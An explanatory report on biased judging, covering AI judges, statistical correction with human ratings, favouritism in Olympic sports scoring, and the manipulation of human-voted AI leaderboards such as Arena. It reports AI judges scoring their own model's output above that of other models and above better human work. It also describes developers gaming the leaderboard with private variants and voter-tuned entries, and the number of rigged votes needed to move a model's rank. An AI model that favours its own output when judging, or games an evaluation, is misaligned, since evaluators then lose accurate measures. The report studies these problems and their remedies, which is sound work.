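AI judges may favour answers from their own model or company. To measure this, Burkert and colleagues compared each AI judge's score for a translation with the average of the other two judges' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges rated translations by their own company's models 0.025 points higher, and those by the same model 0.035 points higher. Most of the effect came from Google's judge. The best and worst translation models differed by about 1.7 points on the harder sentences, so this bias would rarely change a ranking.

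However, the method can detect only a preference that the other AI judges lack. If all three scored AI-written text higher than people do, their scores would still match. Hong's results from Epoch AI's November 2026 tests suggest a more serious problem, since the models rated their own output above better human work. This bias matters most in tests like GDPval, where an AI judge could rate models above professionals before they had overtaken them. Adding judges from other companies would not help if they had the same bias.

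### Correcting AI scores with human ratings

Prediction-powered inference offers a way to use a biased judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts it with the usual approach of trying to build a better judge. The developer accepts that the AI judge is biased, measures the bias on a random sample of items that people have also rated, and subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula, which in words is

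$$\text{estimate} = \text{AI average on all items} - \text{average of (AI score} - \text{human score) on the sample}.$$

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers. People check a random 100 of those answers and pass 70, while the AI judge passed 78 of the same 100. It passed nine that people failed and failed one that people passed. Its pass rate on the sample was therefore 8 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 80% − 8% = 72%.

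| Ratings used | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI scores, uncorrected | 80% | ±2.5 points |
| 100 human ratings | 70% | ±9 points |
| Both, with the correction | 72% | ±6 points |

The uncorrected AI result has the smallest margin of error, but that margin leaves out the judge's bias. In the corrected estimate, the AI scores reduce the random error, making it about as precise as 200 human ratings would be. It estimates how the kind of people who rated the sample, whether experts or ordinary users, would rate all 1,000 answers. Any bias that the human raters share will remain.

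The saving depends on how closely the AI judge follows the people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human ratings that the corrected result is worth as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho_{\text{AI}}^2\,(1 - n/N)},$$

where $n$ is the number of items that people rate, $N$ is the total number of items and $\rho_{\text{AI}}$ is the correlation between the AI judge's scores and the human ones. With 30 human ratings, 300 items and a squared correlation of 0.4, the result is worth 47 human ratings, a gain of only 17. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can save more than half the human ratings when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. A developer testing a new flagship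 model will often be in this position.

The correction is necessary even when an AI panel agrees well with people. Arawjo averaged the scores of six AI judges from different companies for 860 essays on four topics. On a random sample, the averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which many researchers would accept. The AI scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The AI judges overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. After the correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

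In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, false findings were most common when the AI judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This makes sense because a precise judge has little random error to hide a small bias.

People must rate a random sample. If they check only the answers that the AI judge rated with low confidence, the correction will miss the judge's high-confidence errors. When comparing two models, the developer needs a sample from each, because a judge biased toward long answers will overrate the wordier model. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items per model, and warns against using the same items to adjust the judge's prompt, since this makes the judge's errors look smaller than they are.

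Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but not the verdicts on individual items. In the example, the developer learns that about 72% of the answers are acceptable but still doesn't know which of the 800 that passed should have failed. People would have to read more of the answers to find a few dangerous ones.

### Should AI judges replace lay raters?

Many developers hire crowd workers only because experts cost too much, and AI judges seem to be better substitutes for experts. AI judges came closer to the experts than crowd workers did on empathy, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, the AI judge alone predicted experts better than a human panel of mostly crowd workers. AI judges are also cheaper and can apply detailed guidelines, which crowd workers tend not to read, according to Kumar and colleagues. Some crowd workers may already be using AI, and Arawjo cites evidence that this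 increasingly affects their ratings, so developers may be paying human rates for ratings from an unknown model.

This is a good argument for replacing lay raters who stand in for experts, but not for replacing those whose own preferences the developer wants to measure. Other people's ratings predicted the crowd workers' choices far better than the AI judge did. A few AI judges that share most of their errors also can't show how opinion varies among hundreds of users.

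Asking a model to play the part of a user does not solve this. Arawjo explains that a model that sees only the product will make the same prediction for every user. The correction then cannot make the estimate any better than the human ratings alone would.

A developer who uses lay raters in place of experts can run a pilot to test whether an AI judge would do better. Experts, crowd workers and the AI judge could all rate the same 100 random answers. The developer could then use whichever cheap source correlates better with the experts for its cost, and have experts rate a new random sample in the main study to correct for its errors. This correction method, prediction-powered inference, works with any cheap score, including a crowd worker's.

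## Which rules have limited biased judging in sport?

Judges in sport sometimes want a particular competitor to win, often one from their own country. Sports federations have tried to limit the effect on results by changing how they combine scores, whether they reveal which judge gave each score, and who picks the judges. Because competitions publish their results, economists have been able to check which of these changes worked.

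### One generous judge in six

Suppose five judges give a ski run 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94, and a sixth honestly thinks it deserves 92. The mean, the median (here the average of the two middle scores) and the trimmed mean (which here leaves out the highest and lowest scores) are then all 92. If the sixth judge gives 99 instead, the mean rises by 1.17 points, but the median and the trimmed mean rise by only 0.5.

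The trimmed mean still rises by 0.5 points because the 99 replaces the 94 as the highest score, so the 94 now counts. The sixth judge gains nothing by going above 94, however, since a 94 would have raised the trimmed mean by the same amount. A 94 would have raised the plain mean by only 0.33 points. Trimming therefore protects well against wild scores but not against mild exaggeration.

Dropping one score from each end also gives little protection once a second judge cheats. In this table, the judges who would honestly have given 90, 91 and 92 join the sixth judge one at a time:

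| Judges who give 99 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.00 | 92.00 | 92.00 |
| 1 | 93.17 | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| 2 | 94.67 | 94.50 | 93.50 |
| 3 | 96.00 | 96.25 | 96.50 |
| 4 | 97.17 | 97.75 | 99.00 |

The median protects best against cheating when two judges cheat, and worst when four do. If a majority of the judges agree on a score, that score becomes the median, whereas under the mean the honest minority would still pull the result down a little.

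The median is also less precise than the mean when all the judges are honest. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of nine judges is only about as precise as the mean of six. The trimmed mean is a compromise, since dropping the top and bottom of nine scores raises the variance by only about 6%.

### When a judge has no reason to exaggerate

Using the median score can also remove judges' incentive to exaggerate. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) cites a 1980 proof by the economist Hervé Moulin. The proof assumes that each judge has an ideal final score for a performance and likes the result less the further it is from that ideal, in either direction. Under the median rule, no judge can then do better than by giving their ideal score, whatever the others do.

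Take the five judges who gave 90 to 94, and suppose the one who gave 93 wants the result to be 93. The median is 92. Raising the 93 to 99 leaves the median at 92, and lowering it below 92 moves the result further from what the judge wants. With the mean, the same judge could raise the result from 92 to 93 by giving 98. (The argument needs an odd number of judges, or a rule that picks one of the two middle scores. When the median averages those two, a judge in the middle can still gain by exaggerating.)

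Moulin's theorem offers limited reassurance, because it defines an "honest" score as the one the judge wants the skier to get. A judge who wants a compatriot to get 99 is therefore honest in giving 99. The theorem also considers one score at a time, so it doesn't cover a judge who cares only about who wins, or who has promised a vote in return for a favour in another event. And if most of the judges want the same wrong result, they will get it without exaggerating.

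Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. Krumer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people dividing a budget between projects voted sincerely more often under the median than under the mean. In another, from 2023, people misreported their wishes under every rule, but by less as the trimming increased.

### Skating hides its judges

Figure skating used a form of median for decades. Each judge ranked the skaters, and if five of the nine judges ranked a skater first, that skater won, even if the other four ranked them last. At the 2002 Olympics, five judges put a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge said her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for support for a French couple in ice dance. She later withdrew the statement, but the International Skating Union suspended her for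 misconduct, and the Canadians received a second set of gold medals.

*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) studies the reforms that followed. In the 2002–03 season, the ISU enlarged the panels at major championships from 9 judges to 14, stopped revealing which judge gave which score, and began dropping some judges' scores at random. Over the next two seasons, it replaced the rankings with a points system in which judges graded each jump, spin or lift, and the result was a trimmed mean of their scores. Panels shrank to 12 judges under the new system, and to 9 in 2008–09 to save money.

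The ISU argued that anonymity would protect honest judges. A judge under pressure to join a deal could agree and then secretly vote the other way, so deals would be worth less. Opponents replied that anonymity would also protect dishonest judges, because outsiders could no longer check whether judges favoured their own countries. The US federation declined to use anonymous scores at its national competitions.

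Anonymity also made bias harder to study, because researchers could no longer compare one judge's scores with another's. Zitzewitz instead compared the same skaters' results at events with and without a judge from their country. He adjusted for how generous the scoring was in each round and for whether skaters were competing at home. The data covered 146 events from 2000 to 2009.

Skaters scored higher when they had a compatriot on the panel, both before and after the reforms. Under the new points system, the advantage was about 0.6 points in a round where the average score was 59. Having a compatriot on the panel made no difference to the parts of the score that depend on a formula or on obvious faults such as falls, which suggests that the skaters did not simply perform better when a compatriot was judging.

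The advantage was about 20% larger after the ISU introduced anonymity. The increase was not statistically significant, so it does not show that anonymity made bias worse. But the advantage did not fall, even though bigger panels should have diluted a single judge's influence. Anonymity, random dropping and bigger panels all began in the same season, so their effects cannot be separated in the data.

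### The other eight judges

Before the reforms, scores were attributed to named judges, so Zitzewitz could trace why skaters scored higher when a judge from their country was on the panel. That judge's own scores accounted for only 25–30% of the advantage. The other 70–75% came from the rest of the panel, who also scored those skaters higher.

The other judges each gave a much smaller bonus than the compatriot, but there were more of them. Suppose the compatriot adds 3 points to a skater's score and each of the other eight judges adds 1. The others contribute 8 of the 11 extra points, or 73%. If all nine would have given the same score without the bonuses, the mean rises by 1.22 points. The trimmed mean still rises by 1.00, because trimming removes the compatriot's extra 2 points but not the 1 point that every judge added.

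Zitzewitz suspects vote trading. Under the new system, skaters also did slightly better when their country had a judge on the panel for another discipline, such as ice dance for a pairs skater. The effect was about a quarter as large as the effect of having a judge on their own panel. A shared national taste can't easily explain why a German judge would score a French skater higher when a French judge is present. But judges may also be reluctant to disagree with a colleague, and their motives can't be determined from the data. We also can't tell from the data which scores were right, since a judge from the skater's country could be correcting an unfair prejudice against the skater.

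### Why random dropping adds noise

A computer picked nine of the panel's 12 judges at random, and only their scores went into the trimmed mean. According to the ISU, a group of colluding judges would have to be bigger to be sure of its result. The group would need eight of the 12 judges to guarantee five of the nine, because the computer might drop three of them.

However, random dropping does not reduce a biased judge's influence on average. In a simple mean, a judge has a 3/4 chance of being among the nine and, if chosen, carries 1/9 of the weight. The judge's expected weight is therefore 1/12, the same as if all 12 scores had counted.

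The draw also leaves close results partly to chance. Suppose 12 judges' estimates of the gap between two skaters have a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of nine judges drawn at random will typically differ from the average of all 12 by about half a point. In the women's short programme at the 2006 European Championships, only 0.01 points separated second place from third.

The statistician John Emerson checked all 220 ways to choose nine judges from the 12 at that event and found that only 50 produced the published ranking, as Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* reports. Zitzewitz also cites Emerson's finding that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if all the judges' scores had counted. In 2010 the ISU began shuffling the order of the listed scores, which prevented this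 kind of check.

### Who picks the judges

Ski jumping, like skating, has judges who favour their compatriots, but the two sports choose their Olympic judges differently. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that ski jumping's international federation picked the judges and tended to choose the least biased, while in skating the national federations picked them and tended to choose the most biased.

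Judges in the two sports therefore had different incentives. Ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at minor events than at major ones, perhaps because visible bias could have kept them from judging at the Olympics. Skating judges were more biased at minor events, where a federation could see how loyal they were.

In ski jumping, the other four judges also marked a jumper down very slightly when a compatriot was on the panel, which cancelled the compatriot's bonus, whereas in skating the other judges added to it. Zitzewitz's comparison covers only two sports, which differ in more than how they choose judges, so it can't prove that central selection caused the better behaviour in ski jumping. But the results are consistent with the judges' incentives, and changing who picks the judges requires few resources.

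Choosing judges by their record is like giving more weight to raters who have done well in the past. It also gives judges who hope to be picked again a reason to be fair, provided that the people who choose them want fairness.

Skating kept much of its old system. Under ISU (2025) rules, lists of officials are based primarily on nominations from national federations. For the 2026 Olympics, Skate Canada, the Canadian federation, had a committee of five choose its judge, and its president and chief executive were both members. The president and chief executive may have chosen scrupulously, but part of their job is to help Canadian skaters succeed.

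### Freeski judges before and after trimming

Until recently, nobody had measured how trimming changes the scores real judges give, rather than the result calculated from them. Krumer and colleagues studied this in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow and each judge gives every run one score out of 100. Before the 2018–19 season, five judges scored each run and every score counted. From that season, panels usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores no longer counted.

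The data cover 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs between 2012–13 and 2023–24. Krumer and colleagues compared each judge's score for a compatriot with the other judges' scores for the same run, and adjusted for how lenient the judge was that season.

| | Extra points for a compatriot, before trimming | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Men's finals | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Women's finals | 0.48 | 0.47 |

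Overall favouritism was statistically significant before trimming, but the favouritism that remained afterwards was not. Before the change, judges gave a male compatriot the panel's highest score 28% of the time, when 20% would have been fair for a panel of five. Afterwards they did so 19% of the time, close to the fair share of 17% for a panel of six. For women, the figure fell from 28% to 21%, which was still significantly above the fair share.

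Dropping the highest and lowest scores may have discouraged favouritism by making it more embarrassing. The official results now show the dropped scores crossed out next to the judge's number, so anyone can see which judge gave an extreme score. A judge who exaggerates also gains less, because the extreme scores don't count.

The contrast between "significant" and "not significant" overstates the evidence for a fall. The overall change was −0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.57 to +0.09, which includes zero. The fall was significant in men's finals, but there was little change in women's finals. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judging may be more subjective in women's events, though they could not test this.

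Two other changes could have reduced the measured favouritism. Panels grew from five judges to six, which makes any one judge's gap from the rest look smaller. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could explain a reduction of at most 20% if judges otherwise behaved as before, but the observed reduction was 66%. From about the 2019–20 season, software alerted the head judge when scores were unusually far apart. The alert may itself have discouraged biased scores, although judges' scores for the same run did not become more alike overall.

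Snowboard halfpipe has always used trimming, so it would make a useful comparison. If favouritism also fell there over the same years, something other than the new rule was probably responsible.

The bias could change scores only slightly. With five judges and no trimming, an extra 0.37 points from one judge raises a skier's average by about 0.07. Trimming may well work better where the bias is larger, but it may fail if most of the advantage comes from the rest of the panel, as it does in skating.

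### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

By the 2026 Winter Olympics, skating had resumed publishing every judge's marks. In the ice dance, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 1.43 points, 225.82 to 224.39. Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) reports that the French judge scored the French couple nearly eight points higher than the Americans in the free dance, the second of the event's two parts. Almost 17,000 people signed a petition for an investigation.

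Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans in the free dance, according to AP (2026). The marks in ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) give these margins when each judge's grades are converted to points:

| Judge | Preferred couple | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (French) | France | 7.7 |
| 2 | United States | 0.7 |
| 3 | France | 4.3 |
| 4 | United States | 0.02 |
| 5 | United States | 4.1 |
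| 6 | France | 1.0 |
| 7 | United States | 1.3 |
| 8 | United States | 3.7 |
| 9 | France | 3.2 |

A majority rule would have given the free dance to the Americans by five votes to four. The official method gave it to the French:

| Rule for the free dance | Winner |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean of each mark, then added up (official) | France by 0.97 |
| Mean of all nine judges' margins | France by 0.71 |
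| Mean after dropping the largest margin on each side | France by 0.40 |
| Median margin | United States by 0.02 |
| Majority of judges | United States, 5 to 4 |

The majority was so narrow that the French would have won under all of these rules if the fourth judge had raised one French element by one grade.

The Americans might not have won gold under a majority rule, either. The other 0.46 points of the French lead came from the rhythm dance, the first part of the event. Five of the nine judges scored the French higher in that part, according to the marks in ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), so each couple would have won one part. NBC Olympics attributes the rhythm dance gap to a separate technical panel, which lowered the difficulty level of an American element. That element was worth 0.75 points less than the French couple's version, which is more than the 0.46-point gap.

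### What the trimming missed

The ISU replied that it had "full confidence in the scores given". It said that a range of scores is normal, that dropping the highest and lowest scores for each element reduces the effect of outliers, and that a technical panel and an assessment committee provide further checks.

Trimming did not reduce the French judge's influence here, though. Without her marks, the Americans would have won the free dance by about 0.1 points instead of losing it by 0.97, a shift of about 1.1 points. With an untrimmed mean, her marks would have shifted the margin by only about 0.9 points.

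Many of the French judge's marks for the Americans counted because the ISU trims each mark separately. *Less human, more AI* (Smith, 2026) incorrectly reports that her points for them did not count because her total was the lowest of the nine. She gave the lowest grade on seven of their nine elements, but at least one other judge gave the same grade each time, and the rule drops only one of the tied grades. A judge who lowers every mark by one grade can produce a large difference in the total without any single mark being an outlier. Trimming the judges' overall margins between the two teams would have excluded hers and reduced the French lead to 0.40 points.

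Trimming can also remove a harsh mark that was justified. During the French couple's twizzles, a series of fast travelling turns, Cizeron made what AP calls a glaring mistake. One judge gave the element a grade of 0, on a scale from −5 to +5, while the other eight gave it between 2 and 4. The rule discarded the 0, as it would have done whether the judge was biased or was the only one who saw the error or took it seriously.

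None of this proves that the French judge was biased. Three other judges also preferred the French couple, two of them by more than three points, which is not the "slim margin" that AP describes. A post in *2026 Olympics* (2026), a thread on the fan forum Golden Skate, points out that the American judge preferred the Americans by over four points. That was the largest margin in the Americans' favour, and the French judge's was the largest in favour of the French. Without these two judges, a plain mean of the other seven would still have put the French ahead in the free dance by 0.4 points.

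A judge's record over many events would be better evidence. Newsday (2026) reports that the same judge had strongly favoured the French couple in the rhythm dance too, and that removing all her scores would have given gold to the Americans. But scores from even two or three events with the same couples can't distinguish favouritism for a country from a sincere preference for one couple's style. A fairer test would compare her scores for many French skaters with other judges' scores for the same performances.

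The ISU already has software that flags anomalous scores, and a commission decides whether they were justified. Repeated errors can lead to sanctions. This should discourage judges from departing too far from the panel, but like trimming, it can miss bias spread across several judges. If most of a skater's advantage comes from small bonuses by the other judges, as it did in Zitzewitz's early data, no single score will look anomalous. To detect this, the ISU would also need to check whether a skater's scores across the whole panel depend on which countries have judges there.

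### What skating has changed since

*Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (The Star, 2026) reports that before the Olympic dispute, the ISU already planned to measure judges' consistency across events, identify its best officials and help the weaker ones improve. At the ISU's congress in June, a company called Maelstrom presented its analysis of judges' performance to the national federations, but ISU (2026) does not report the results.

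In July the union created the post of Head of Officials for figure skating and appointed Emilie Billow, a former member of one of its technical committees. According to the ISU (2026), the role covers the training and evaluation of officials and their appointment to ISU events. This could bring skating closer to ski jumping's system, in which the people who measure bias also decide who judges. The effect depends largely on whether Billow can choose freely or must pick from the national federations' nominees, because she will have few good judges to choose from if each federation still nominates only its most loyal ones.

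The ISU has also spent two years testing cameras that track skaters and measure, for example, the height and rotation of jumps. Smith reports that it intends to give judges these data first and perhaps use them in the scores later, starting with singles skating and reaching ice dance last. Cameras could settle factual questions, such as whether a skater completed a turn, and leave judges more time for the rest. But Zitzewitz found no advantage from having a compatriot on the panel in the parts of the score that were already objective. The advantage appeared in the grades and the marks for overall quality, and was largest in ice dance.

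Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) reported in October that the International Skating Union (ISU) will discuss whether to let skaters contest judges' scores. An appeal could correct a clear mistake, such as a high grade for an element with an obvious error. It would be less effective against a judge who had raised or lowered every mark by one grade, because each mark could be defended on its own. To address this kind of bias, the ISU would have to let skaters challenge a judge's whole set of marks and decide who should hear the appeal.

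## How can human ratings of AI models be captured, and what prevents it?

A skating federation can nominate a judge for an event in which its own skaters compete. An AI developer that tests its own model often has much more control, because it can choose the raters, put pressure on them, select the outputs they see and decide which results to publish. If voting is open to the public, anyone with an interest in the result can add false votes.

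Skating and Eurovision have had documented cases of biased judge selection, pressure on judges and vote swapping. In AI, the best-documented cases involve selecting which outputs raters saw and which results the public saw. Most of these cases come from a single leaderboard.

### How Arena ranks models

Arena is the voting site that Lee analysed under its first name, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and visitors vote between two unnamed models' answers to their own requests. Votes on models that a visitor has picked by name do not count towards the ranking, Arena explains. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

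$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 2-point lead wins 50.3%. The leading models are often about 2 points apart. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 (±4), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By Lee's formula, confirming a 2-point lead would take over 300,000 direct comparisons. The top ten models were all within about 15 points of each other, so even a small unfair advantage can move a model several places.

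### The Llama 4 model that topped up its charm

In April 2025 Meta entered LMArena's rankings with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. The entry ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model, which lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. TechCrunch reported that the public model later ranked 32nd.

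Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a response quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

The model could have placed second without any fake votes, because voters may have honestly preferred the answers they saw. More voters would only have confirmed that ranking. The remedy is to test the version that people will use. Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference, but the rule depends on Arena detecting it.

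### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting those on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had tested ten. A developer could see each variant's score, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

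The highest-scoring of many variants may be better than the rest or just lucky. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so Arena is right that the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would have gained four places.

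The size of this advantage is disputed. In their main text, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points from picking the best of 20 simulated variants, but a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten. Arena objects in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ. In its own simulation with identical models, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

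Arena's figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a score has a typical error of about 6 points, and the most overestimated of 50 such scores should be about 14 points too high. If the chosen model collects another 27,000 votes after its release, the new votes dilute an 11-point advantage to about 1 point.

However, new votes do not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them (the margins of error overlapped slightly). Arena sees helping developers find their best model this way as a benefit. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want the same things as a model's other users, but the Llama 4 episode suggests that a developer can also tune a model to the voters' taste.

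Arena first answered that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which stops developers from reporting their highest test score. Willison objected that this missed the main complaint, because the scores of the rejected variants stay hidden. Readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a developer succeeded on the first attempt or the 27th.

The researchers and Arena also disagree about fairness between developers. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all comparison data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 30% between them. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

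Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for and that Cohere had tested nine. It promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier rules had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs in the months they studied.

### What Arena changed

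Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes that make manipulation or bias less likely:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Arena removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns |
| September 2025 | A privately tested model's score counts as "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its release |
| January 2026 | Arena applies its filters, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity, more consistently |
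| March 2026 | Only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos |
| May 2026 | Arena corrects for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company that had answered earlier in the chat |

The January change moved the rankings only slightly. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, one of five reforms that Singh and colleagues had proposed. They had found that Arena had in effect retired 205 models but officially listed only 47.

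Arena did not adopt the two most important proposals: publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, so they can hide bad ones. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it does not stop, and it publishes the score.

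Besides testing privately, a developer can get several chances at a high ranking by publicly entering the same model more than once. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using Arena's scores from January 2026. In the simulation, a single duplicate raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, where luck matters most.

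Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of the same model, which score 1,052 and 1,069. The second copy would keep its 1,069 if the developer had ranked it higher, but would otherwise drop to 1,052. The developer can't know beforehand which copy will be lucky, so entering a second one doesn't help. The rule could distort the leaderboard if a developer ranks its models wrongly, so they suggest ignoring the developer's order once there are enough votes to separate the models.

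Arena now has a financial interest in the companies it ranks, because its paid evaluation service sells model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. The service reached annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, and it described itself as a neutral third party (IT之家, 2026, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*). There is no evidence that customers get better scores. Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work, but they cannot check the votes it keeps private.

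### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it took first place from another version of GPT-4.

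This is a worst case, because an algorithm searched for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would rarely change the result. The finding reflects how close the top two were more than the quality of the voting. Huang and colleagues could also change the top team in a ranking based on 109,892 NBA games by removing 17 of them.

Adding false votes takes more effort. In simulations based on Arena's real votes, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that fewer than 1,000 false votes could generally move a high-ranked model by one place, and that moving it by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank in a replica of the leaderboard containing 1.7 million votes.

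Arena's random pairing makes such an attack easier to notice. In one simulation, it took 3,127 false votes to raise the fifth-placed model to first, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them because the model appeared in few of the pairs. Arena already had bot protection, usage limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more tests to confirm that visitors are human. These defences make an attack more expensive, but they can't stop someone willing to hire many real people. Checks on voting patterns miss careful attackers unless Arena adds noise to the published scores, which makes the leaderboard less accurate.

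In January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. But bettors as well as developers have a motive to do so. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists one with $77,500 in trades on whether a new Claude model would enter the leaderboard with at least 1,530 points.

Careless voters may be a bigger everyday problem than dishonest ones. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward answers that look impressive. Surge AI sells human ratings, so it benefits from doubts about free ones. Its disagreement alone does not prove the voters wrong, especially on questions of taste.

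### Raters who ask a chatbot

If paid lay raters use a chatbot to do their work, it can influence a panel's ratings without anyone planning it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had 44 crowd workers summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

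Both studies used writing tasks. Raters who only click on the better answer have less reason to use a chatbot, but they also leave no text that could reveal it, so their rate of chatbot use could be higher or lower than in these studies.

Raters who copy the same chatbot also copy its mistakes. Suppose 30 people rate an answer and ten of them use the same chatbot's verdict. If the chatbot's error is as large as a typical person's, and the chatbot and the other 20 raters err independently, the variance of the panel's average error is (20 + 10²)/30² = 0.13 times that of one person's error. The panel is as precise as 7.5 independent raters. If precautions cut the number of copiers to five, it is as precise as 18.

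The chatbot may also be the model the panel is judging, or come from the same company. Its preference for its own work would then enter the results as human opinion. A developer can check for this by comparing the panel's ratings with those of popular chatbots, and by having some raters work under supervision.

### Who picks and pays the experts?

Developers usually recruit the experts for their own evaluations, either directly or through contractors. OpenAI did so for GDPval, and it chose the 262 physicians who helped build HealthBench. Public accounts of such evaluations tend to describe the experts' qualifications in detail but give much less information about their pay or whether their earlier judgments affected who got more work.

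An expert who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer, but no public case shows that this has changed the result of an AI evaluation. In the original results of GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked ahead of OpenAI's models. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for graders to favour a company, but a developer could still choose graders who like its models' style.

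Contractors can have conflicts of interest too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about private evaluators such as Scale AI, which uses its own experts to rank models and also does business with the models' developers. If the same experts help train a model and later grade it, they may prefer answers that match their earlier advice. In June 2025, Meta, whose models Scale ranks, bought a 49% stake in the company.

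The best evidence on how much capture matters comes from pollution inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system at a random half of the factories they studied. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit.

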